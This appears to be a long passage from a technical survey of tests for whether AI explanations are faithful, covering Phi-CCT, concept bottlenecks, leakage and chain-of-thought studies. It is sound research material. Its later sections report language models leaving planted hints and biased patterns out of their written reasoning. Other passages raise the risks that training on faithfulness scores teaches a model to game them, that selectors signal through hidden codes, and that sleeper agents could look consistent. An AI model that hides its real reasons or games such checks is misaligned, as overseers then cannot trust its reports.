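CCT can reverse a ranking based on the disclosure rate. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations mentioned about 76% of answer-changing words on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, and about 71% on e-SNLI, which contains sentence pairs like the one about the horses. But the CCT score was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

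Phi-CCT, a simpler test that Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. It can therefore be used with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

### Phi-CCT by hand

Suppose a researcher makes 200 insertions. Of these, 40 change the answer, and the explanations mention 10 of them. The other 160 leave the answer unchanged, and the explanations mention 16 of those.

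| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Answer stays the same | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate of unnecessary mentions is 16/160, or 10%. To get Phi-CCT, multiply the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

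Phi-CCT = (10 × 144 − 30 × 16) / √(40 × 160 × 26 × 174) = 960 / 5,381 ≈ 0.18

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every word that changed the answer and no others. A score of 0 would mean that knowing whether an explanation mentioned a word didn't help predict whether the word changed the answer. Here it helps a little, since 20% of all inserted words changed the answer, compared with 38% (10 out of 26) of those the explanations mentioned.

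The score is also imprecise because it is based on only 200 insertions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.31, and it would be wider if many of the insertions were in the same few sentences. Siegel and colleagues used 20,000 insertions per dataset.

Now suppose the model always mentions the inserted word. It mentions all 40 words that changed the answer, so its disclosure rate is 100%, but it also mentions all 160 that didn't. The top of the fraction becomes 40 × 0 − 0 × 160 = 0. The bottom is also zero because one column is empty, so the correlation is undefined. Cheah and colleagues count it as zero, which makes sense because a mention no longer helps the reader predict whether the word changed the answer. The chance is 20% for a mentioned word, the same as for any insertion. A model that never mentions the word also scores zero.

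### The effect of length on the score

Phi-CCT still has a weakness that matters for systems with several levels of detail. Suppose we instruct the model in the example to explain itself comprehensively, and it now mentions 24 of the 40 words that changed the answer (60%) and 64 of the 160 that did not (40%). The gap between the two rates has grown from 15 to 20 percentage points, yet Phi-CCT falls from 0.18 to 0.16, because most of the additional mentions are of words that didn't change the answer.

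The score also depends on how often insertions change the answer. If the rates stay at the original 25% and 10% but 1,960 insertions leave the answer unchanged instead of 160, Phi-CCT drops to 0.07, although the model discloses influence exactly as before. Changes can be this rare in practice. On ComVE, a dataset in which one of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. Siegel and colleagues found that this model scored as more faithful on both CCT and Phi-CCT when instructed to be concise.

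Another measure, F-AUROC, is intended to deal with both problems. The researcher asks the model for explanations of several lengths and plots each length as a point, with the rate of unnecessary mentions on the horizontal axis and the disclosure rate on the vertical axis. Straight lines join the outermost points to the corners that represent never mentioning and always mentioning the word. F-AUROC is the area under these lines. It is 0.5 if the explanations carry no information about influence and 1 if they identify it perfectly.

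With the short and comprehensive explanations above, the points are (0.10, 0.25) and (0.40, 0.60), and the area is 0.62. Adding more insertions that don't change the answer doesn't affect the area as long as the rates stay the same. F-AUROC describes what a model can do over a range of lengths, but a user usually sees only one, so a designer still needs the two rates for the length the system will display.

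A model trained on any of these scores could learn to raise its score without giving more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues warn that it might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, or to be honest except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Cheah and colleagues have already done this kind of training, using a reward derived from Phi-CCT in reinforcement learning.

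### Predicting the model's behaviour

Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. One group sees the model's past answers with explanations, another sees the answers alone, and both predict its answers to new cases. The difference in their accuracy is the benefit of the explanations. A second language model can also make the predictions in place of people.

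This approach uses the meaning of the whole explanation instead of searching for one word. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who reads "low risk because she has asthma" would predict a higher risk score for the same patient without asthma. A doctor who reads "young, with normal blood pressure" would predict no change. Running the model on the record with asthma removed would show which explanation was right.

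The test's results depend heavily on the choice of new cases. If the model usually behaves sensibly, people can predict its behavior from common sense, and a merely plausible explanation may seem to help. If the test reuses the original input, the explanation can reveal the answer. An explanation can also predict well without being true. For example, "It chooses the longest option" would correctly predict the choices of a model that actually chooses the most detailed option, as long as the most detailed options are also the longest.

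A failed test is also hard to interpret. Participants in the HiBRIDGE experiment predicted the robot's next move no better with explanations than without them. The explanations may have been uninformative, or the move may have been too hard to predict in the time available.

### Intervening on activations

All the tests so far treat the network as a black box, whereas activation patching changes its internal computation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

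Copying activations from one run of a network into another could supply the evidence missing for the lung-nodule networks Elton criticised. Suppose a network labels a nodule malignant and outputs "spiky" as its explanation. A researcher could take the activations thought to represent spikiness from that scan and copy them into the run for a smooth, benign nodule. If the diagnosis moves towards malignant, those activations affect it; if not, the explanation loses support. Elton's measure of shared information couldn't distinguish these two cases.

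The result depends on identifying the right activations. If the copied activations also represent the nodule's size, the size may have changed the diagnosis. The patched network may be in a state that no real scan would produce, and another part of the network may compensate for the change and hide a real effect. The researcher needs access to the network's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Interchange interventions, which use the same operation to test whether a simple account matches a detailed one, have the same problems.

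### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most of these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. Inserting a word and searching for it in the explanation, for example, compares one output with another. A faithful explanation should be consistent with the model's behaviour, but consistency doesn't show that the explanation came from the process that produced the answer. One part of a network might produce the answer while a largely separate part generates an explanation that fits it. Parcalabescu and Frank also mention "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that could look consistent.

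CC-SHAP is a measure designed to get closer to the model's inner workings. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two patterns. If three input words contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the explanation, the CC-SHAP score is 0.18/0.54, or about 0.33. Identical patterns would score 1.

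CC-SHAP doesn't require inserting words or searching for mentions of them, but it takes about four minutes per example. A model could also rely on the same words for different reasons in its answer and its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure, like the others, tests self-consistency rather than faithfulness, and they leave measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that changing an input reveals something about the model's reasoning. If adding "greyish" changes the answer, the answer depends on that word in that sentence, whatever happens inside the network. Researchers can then check whether the explanation mentions this dependence. Siegel and colleagues also doubted that examining a model's internals is automatically more reliable. Burns and colleagues had developed a method to detect from activations when a model gives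 an answer it "knows" to be false, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

This reply is convincing about the influence of the inserted word. If an explanation omits a word that changed the answer, it has left out a cause, and we can establish that without examining the network's internals. If the explanation mentions the word, that is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model might have guessed that such a word would matter to a person. Siegel and colleagues themselves raised this possibility in 2025. On common-sense tasks, a competent model may solve a problem the way people expect, so training it to write plausible explanations could make them accurate by coincidence. That coincidence would be least dependable when people would reject the model's real reasons, which is when oversight matters most.

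### How far the tests agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 models, with 100 examples for each of five tasks. For the smallest Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations classed as faithful ranged from 1% on a test that plants a suggested answer in the question to 65% on a word insertion test.

The results for GPT-2, a much weaker model, show how such gaps can arise. On e-SNLI, GPT-2 tended to keep its answer whatever the researchers changed. It therefore scored 100% on the tests that reward a stable answer, in which the researchers planted a suggestion or reworded its chain of thought. It scored 0% when they cut the chain short, added mistakes or replaced it with dots, because those tests require the answer to change. Both sets of scores are therefore weak evidence about the quality of its explanations.

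The 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues makes a larger comparison, covering 75 models, but the tests it compares are more closely related. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores across models, datasets and prompts, while the disclosure rate accounted for only 9%. This is good evidence that Phi-CCT, the simpler version, can replace CCT. However, it doesn't independently confirm that either test measures faithfulness, because both use the same insertions and the same record of mentions.

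The two comparisons also gave different results on model size. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relation between size and self-consistency, but Siegel and colleagues found that larger models within a family scored higher on F-AUROC. The newer study, by Siegel and colleagues, used far more data, and when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their runs, scores on many of the older tests varied widely. However, the newer study tested models on ordinary common-sense questions, so it doesn't show that larger models would disclose reasons they had an incentive to hide.

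The result can depend on the type of insertion alone. After Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with random-word insertions, it reached a Phi-CCT of 0.54 on that kind of insertion but only 0.18 on inserted hints about what a user believed. Qwen3 8B didn't show even this limited transfer. A good score for disclosing the influence of random words is therefore weak evidence that a model will disclose the influence of a user's opinion.

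### Choosing tests

The choice should start from the claim that the explanation makes, since no single test covers every kind of claim.

1. Decide whether the question is about an accurate report or about dependence. For dependence, edit the chain of thought before the answer. For an accurate report, change the input or the activations.
2. Change the factors that matter in the application. For a lending system, this means income, age or postcode rather than random adverbs. Include changes that affect the answer and changes that don't.
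3. For written explanations, publish the disclosure rate and the rate of unnecessary mentions alongside Phi-CCT. Compare them with a model that always mentions the change and one that never does.
4. Test every level of detail that users will see. If the system can vary the length of its explanations, add F-AUROC.
5. Add a test that can fail for different reasons, such as simulatability on altered inputs, or activation patching if the internals are available. Read the individual cases where the tests disagree.
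6. Repeat the tests for each new model or checkpoint, with fresh records of which changes affect its answers.

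## Building the explanation into the network

Researchers can insert words or patch activations to look for a link between answer and explanation after training. Engineers can also create the link before training by designing the network to compute the answer from the explanation. The explanation can be a list of weighted concepts, a comparison with stored examples, a few words from the input, or a set of properties that people named in advance. In each design, people can inspect part of the calculation, while an ordinary neural network does the rest.

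### Weighted concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone can read off what each input contributed. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, keeps the sum but lets the weights vary with the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

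Here hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is the weight of that concept for this input. One network computes the concept values and another, usually larger, computes the weights. The explanation is the list of values and weights, which has to be short enough to read.

Suppose a SENN uses three concepts to score how likely a handwritten digit is to be a 7.

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
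|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Closed loop | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Bar at the top | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The score is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.0. Setting the weight of the diagonal stroke to zero would lower it to 0.2. The network computes the score by adding these contributions, whereas a post-hoc method has to estimate them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations to be explicit, faithful and stable. An explanation is explicit if people can understand it immediately, and faithful if the concepts with high relevance scores really matter to the prediction. Explanations are stable if similar inputs get similar explanations.

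The formula alone doesn't keep the explanation stable. A second, slightly noisy scan of the same digit might produce the same concept values but weights of 0.5, −1.5 and 3.7, making the contributions 0.45, −0.3 and 1.85. The score would still be 2.0, but the main reason would be the bar instead of the stroke. A network that can change its weights this freely is no easier to interpret than any other.

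Training therefore adds a penalty to the classification error:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

The first term measures how the score changes when the input changes slightly. The second measures how it would change if the concept values changed and the weights stayed fixed (J is the matrix of the concepts' rates of change). The difference is the part of the change that comes from the weights. The coefficient λ controls how much the penalty counts.

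The penalty is only a proxy for stability, because changes in the weights can cancel out. Between the two scans of the 7, the stroke's contribution falls by 1.35 and the bar's rises by 1.35, so a gradual shift from one set of weights to the other would add nothing to the penalty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability directly by searching near each input for the largest change in the weights relative to the change in the concepts. SENN was consistently more stable on this measure than the post-hoc methods they tested, including LIME. In one example, faint noise changed a network's predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations.

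The loss in accuracy was small on the simple tasks of the time. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, SENN scored 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried. On data about the risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial program, gives to criminal defendants, SENN scored 82.02% and logistic regression scored 78.54%. Logistic regression is a much simpler model, so this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the design loses relative to a neural network of the same size.

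SENN shows exactly how the concepts and weights produce the output, but it doesn't explain the weights, which come from the larger and less transparent of its two networks. The concepts can also be obscure. When SENN learns its own concepts, people have to name them by looking at the training images in which each one is strongest. One concept in the digit experiments seemed to represent diagonal strokes, but images that share a diagonal stroke may also share other properties.

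### Stored examples

A prototype network compares each input with a small set of examples learned during training. Li and colleagues built one before SENN. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat it as a special case of their own approach, in which a concept's value can be the distance between the input and a prototype. Suppose a network stores one husky and one wolf, and a new photograph is at distance 2 from the husky and 5 from the wolf. The network classifies the photograph as a husky and shows the stored husky as the explanation.

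The distances determine the answer, but a viewer may see a different resemblance from the one the network measures. Camburu cites a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background of the picture. A prototype network with the same fault would show a picture of a wolf, and a person would compare the ears and muzzles while the network compared the snow. Networks often measure distance between activations instead of pixels, which makes the mismatch harder to notice because two pictures that look alike to a person can be far apart in the network.

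Example images can also expose such a fault. A SENN trained on small colour photographs mistook a deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". The network's accuracy was 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as normal for its size. Their interpretation of the mistake is plausible, but it is based on looking at the concept's strongest examples. Replacing the blue background and measuring the concept again would test it properly, and the same edit would show what a prototype stands for.

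### Selected words

For text, the explanation can be a few words of the input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a selector that reads a whole text and picks some of its words, and a predictor that receives only those words. They used beer reviews with star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In one review, the rationale for the appearance rating was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

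Nobody marks the right words for the selector. Training minimises this cost:

(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The rationale above has six words and two switches, one at each end. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the rationale's penalty is 6λ₁ + 4λ₁ = 10λ₁. Six isolated words would have twelve switches and a penalty of 30λ₁, so the selector learns to pick phrases. Because each word is either selected or not, training can't adjust a selection slightly. Instead, it samples selections at random and makes those with lower loss more likely.

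Lei and colleagues checked the selections against 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. The share of selected words that were in the sentences marked for that aspect was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting words by attention, the weights some networks use to combine their inputs, gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. The selections took up 7% to 14% of the text.

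Using only the selected words barely reduced accuracy. In the beer reviews, the error with a small selection was close to the error with the full text. On a second task, finding similar questions in a technical forum, selections of about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on a standard measure of search quality, compared with 53.0 for whole question bodies and 60.0 for titles alone.

The high percentages mostly measure plausibility, because they reflect the selector's agreement with people about which sentences were relevant. Lei and colleagues also made agreement easier by training on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated than usual. In the full collection, beers rated highly for taste were usually rated highly for smell too. A model trained on all the reviews might predict the smell rating from praise of the taste, and a faithful rationale would then score badly.

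### Signalling through the selection

The unselected words can affect the answer even though the predictor never receives them, because the selector has read them and its choice of which words to pass on can carry information about the rest.

Camburu constructed a simple model that does this:

| Text contains | Selector picks | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | −0.8 |
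| "good" without either | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0 |

Given "The movie is very good", the model shows "very" as its reason, even though "good" was essential to the prediction. The selector picks "very" only when "good" follows, and the predictor has learned to infer "good" from that choice.

Camburu recommends checking sufficiency before trusting such a model. Given only "very", this one selects nothing and returns 0 instead of 1.

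A model can pass the check even if its selector only signals the verdict through its choice of words or punctuation. For example, a selector might pick a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. If it also picks the comma when given only the comma, the score stays the same and the model passes. A reader would notice a comma, but the selector could use ordinary words such as "beer" and "glass" instead. Editing the unselected words is more informative. If changing "superb" to "awful" in an unselected sentence changes both the selection and the score, the model has used a word that it didn't show.

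These models are constructed, so they prove that signalling is possible but don't show how often trained selectors do it. A selector can also obscure the cause of a prediction by selecting too many words. If a model has learned to associate "bottle" with good reviews, a rationale that includes both "bottle" and "delicious" will look sensible. The length penalty discourages unnecessary words but doesn't rule them out.

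One fix is to train the selector and the predictor separately. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, presents this as a way to avoid the difficulty of training them together. Separate training also makes it harder for the two parts to develop a private code, because they no longer adapt to each other. However, a predictor trained on the selector's fragments can still learn from the pattern of the selector's choices.

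Self-explaining graph networks can also have this weakness. They classify objects such as molecules, represented as atoms joined by bonds, and many of them select a small part of the graph and predict from that part. A selector could keep a carbon atom whenever the molecule is toxic and an oxygen atom whenever it is safe. The selected atom would then be sufficient for the prediction without being the chemical reason for it. Testing such a network therefore requires changing the atoms it left out as well as those it selected.

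### Named concepts and corrections

If people already know which properties matter, they can train a network to report them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models that first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from the concept values alone. One model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

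Naming the concepts in advance reduced the error in predicting them. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the ten clinical features from the activations of a SENN, which had learned its own concepts, the average error was about 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models predicted the features with an average error of about 0.53.

They trained the bottleneck models in three ways, with these results:

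| Training | What the final part learns from | Knee error (scale of 0 to 3) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predicted values, with the concept part already fixed | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predicted values, while both parts train together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knees, but raised it by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on the birds. It reduced error when the birds' backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint model's error was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network.

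A person can correct the value of a concept, which is the most useful feature of this design. Suppose the final part computes severity as 0.5 + 1.0 × narrowing + 0.8 × bone spur. The model predicts 0.9 for narrowing and 1 for bone spur, so the severity is 2.2. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, the severity falls to 1.4. In simulations, replacing two concepts with radiologists' values lowered the average error in knee severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

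Correcting the birds' attributes also helped, though it took several corrections to raise accuracy much. Koh and colleagues call those results optimistic because they assumed that people never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species have the same attributes.

The design guarantees that the answer depends on the image only through the concept values, but the number labelled "bone spur" may still represent more than bone spurs. In one joint model trained with much more weight on the final grade than on the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

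### How concepts leak

Leakage occurs when a concept's value contains information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with an experiment in which the concepts should have been useless.

1. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits.
2. They trained a network to report two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both was always "no", so the true values could not help anyone tell odd from even.
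3. They fixed that network and trained a second one to predict odd or even from its two outputs. Guessing would give 50%, but the second network reached 69%.

The information was in the probabilities. A 9 looks a little like a 4, so its probability of being a 4 might be 0.03, while a 0 gets 0.001. A person would read both as "no", but the second network can learn which small values tend to go with odd digits. The concept network had never been trained on the odd-or-even task, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that its "is a 4" output closely followed the main way the images varied, and that this variation alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

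Joint training makes leakage worse, because the concept part is then trained to pass on anything that improves the answer. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with a single concept each. With only the tenth clinical feature, the joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. Predicting from the true value of that feature gave an error of 0.80, so the joint model's value for it must have carried a great deal of other information. The independent model's error was 0.79, as expected when little information leaks.

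Leakage also explains how an accurate correction can make the final prediction worse. The radiologist's value replaces the whole number, which removes the hidden information that the final part of the network had learned to use.

### Concepts that don't match their names

A model can also predict a concept accurately without representing what the concept's name suggests. Margeloiu and colleagues tested the bird models with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an output. The maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg, and those for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird.

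They admit that saliency methods may be unsuitable for this purpose. But the training data make the finding believable, because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels. A network can recognise a crow from its head and report the leg colour that goes with crows, even if the legs are hidden. Its concept accuracy would be high, but "it has black legs" would be a false account of how it identified the bird. Editing the photograph to change only the leg colour would show whether the network uses the legs.

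### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. In the digit experiment, leakage is 69% − 50%, or 19 percentage points.

A model can leak without such a surplus. Margeloiu and colleagues' joint model had an error of 0.42 with all ten concepts, while their true values gave 0.16. That comparison suggests no leakage, although the same training method leaked badly with one concept at a time. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a score better suited to such cases. It adds concepts one by one, starting with those least related to the answer, and compares predictions from the true and predicted values at each step. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in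 Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly, but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

Several repairs work only in part. Mahinpei and colleagues made an artificial task that depended on three independent properties and gave a model concepts for only two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.999, while a network using the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. When they added an unlabelled third value, it did not reliably capture the missing property, and the named concepts still leaked information. In a separate experiment, forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

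Rounding every concept to "yes" or "no" removes the small differences that revealed the odd digits. But enough yes-or-no answers can together still reveal more about the input than the concepts' names suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists rounding as a repair, along with extensions that model how concepts depend on each other. It also warns that concept embeddings, which represent each concept with many numbers instead of one, tend to amplify leakage.

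### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck model with minimal leakage was right 47.61% of the time. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values was right 73.31% of the time and predicted the named concepts about equally well.

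A model with so many unnamed values may not use the named ones, and then correcting a concept has no effect. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that penalises the model if its answer is still wrong when all the concepts are set to their true values. The final part of the model learns to use the named concepts for what they can provide and the unnamed values for the rest. This loss made corrections work again in several designs where they had stopped working, and increased training time by about 10% in one of them.

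Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the leaky model and the model with minimal leakage. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two training runs of the minimal-leakage model shared 4.45, while a leaky model without the additional loss shared only 2.01.

This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts, but weaker evidence that they account for most of its answer, because many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones. If five named concepts contribute 0.4 each and 500 unnamed values contribute 0.01 each, the named concepts supply 2 of the total 7 points.

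Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. The first point is fair, but the second rests on a confusion between explaining why a bird is a robin and explaining why the model predicted "robin". Twenty-two concepts may be too few to show why a bird is a robin, but in a strict bottleneck they are all that the final part of the model used to predict "robin". The leaky model's final part also uses unnamed values, but it is a simple weighted sum, so a designer could at least display how much of each score came from them.

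### Concepts in language models

Incomplete concepts are an even bigger problem for language models. An engineer can put a layer of named concepts before the part of the model that chooses the next word, but that choice depends on grammar, spelling, facts, names and much else. A strict bottleneck would need an enormous list of concepts to avoid losing accuracy. With a leaky bottleneck, the model could write fluently even if the named concepts explained only a small part of each choice.

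Concept labels have become easier to get because other AI models can now supply them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that bottleneck models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. The method also needs concepts that people can put into words and a labelling model that knows the subject. Better labels would not remove leakage, since *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* points out that even accurately predicted concepts can carry extra information.

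With large language models, researchers more commonly look for concepts after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model's writing changes. Espinosa Zarlenga compares this to correcting a concept in a leaky bottleneck, because one named feature changes while the remaining activations still carry everything else. A change in the writing shows that the feature can influence the text, but measuring how much it contributed to a particular sentence requires removing it while the model writes that sentence.

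## Asking a language model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. The model replied that it had added digit by digit and carried the one, which is the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues had traced the computation inside the network and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The model's reply did not mention the lookup.

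### Before or after the answer

The model in this example explained a sum it had already finished, so the explanation, unlike a chain of thought, can't have helped produce the answer.

A language model generates text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it runs the whole network on the question and the text it has written so far. Once it has written "24% of 30% is 7.2%", that figure is part of the input for every later token, including those in the answer.

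When the model gives its final answer, its input includes the question as well as the chain of thought. If the question contains the remark "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", the remark can lead the model to write arguments for A, which then lead it to answer A. The remark can also influence the final answer directly, whatever the chain says. The model need not mention the professor in either case, so the chain can help cause the answer and still omit the cause that a reader would most want to know.

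### From written explanations to prompted reasoning

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared explaining before answering with explaining afterwards, several years before chains of thought became common. They started from 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers then wrote explanations of the labels. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man leaning over a pickup truck and the second describes a man touching a truck. The worker explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

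One network predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. Adding explanations barely lowered its accuracy, from 84.01% to 83.96%. But when the researchers graded the first 100 test cases, only about 35% of the explanations for correct labels were correct.

They then reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, but the share of correct explanations rose to about 50%, and to 64% when attention was added.

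The order may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the explanation-first networks were also trained only to explain. A "correct" explanation here is a good argument for the label, so correctness is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The explanation-first design resembles a concept bottleneck and can leak information in a similar way. Workers often wrote that one thing "implies" another when the second sentence followed from the first, and "does not imply" when the label was neutral. A network could choose the label from that phrase and ignore the rest of the explanation.

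Large language models made it possible to get written reasoning without collecting explanations for each task. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had models write out intermediate steps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted them with worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues used the instruction "let's think step by step". Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a chain of thought without being told to. Some of this training rewards only a correct final answer, so it favours chains that lead to correct answers, whether or not they describe how the network reached the answer.

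### Biased examples

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether chains of thought mention an influence planted in the prompt. Each prompt contained several solved multiple-choice questions followed by a new one. In the biased version, they reordered the options so that the correct answer to every solved question had the same letter.

When the answer to every example question in a prompt was the same letter, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks, and that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Instead, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

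A reader could find the mistakes in one of these arguments but would have no way to learn about the pattern. The researchers built the prompts to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often such influences arise in ordinary use.

### Altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's chain of thought while keeping the questions the same. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (weights) on eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

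In one test, researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer at that point. They plotted how often this early answer matched the answer after the full chain. The area above the curve measures how much the model relied on the chain. A score of 0 means the answer was settled before the first sentence.

| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Reliance on chain |
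|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. Relying on the chain didn't always improve accuracy much. LogiQA had the second-highest reliance but gained only about one percentage point.

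In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and let the model continue. One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written calculation had clearly affected its answer.

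Replacing the whole chain with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. Both results apply to this model and these tasks, but Barez and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues, who trained models that did solve more problems when given dots.

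Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, models also relied on reasoning less when the sums were easier. These results fit the idea that the written steps matter most on problems a model can't solve without them.

### The hint experiments

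In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues also tested planted influences, this time in reasoning models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a professor's opinion, and others told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

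According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For potentially harmful hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. The models also disclosed hints less often on harder questions.

Claude's chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens when they did not disclose the hint and 1,439 when they did. The Decoder interprets this as a sign that the model puts effort into misleading justifications. Question difficulty could also explain the gap, because harder questions may lead to both longer chains and less disclosure.

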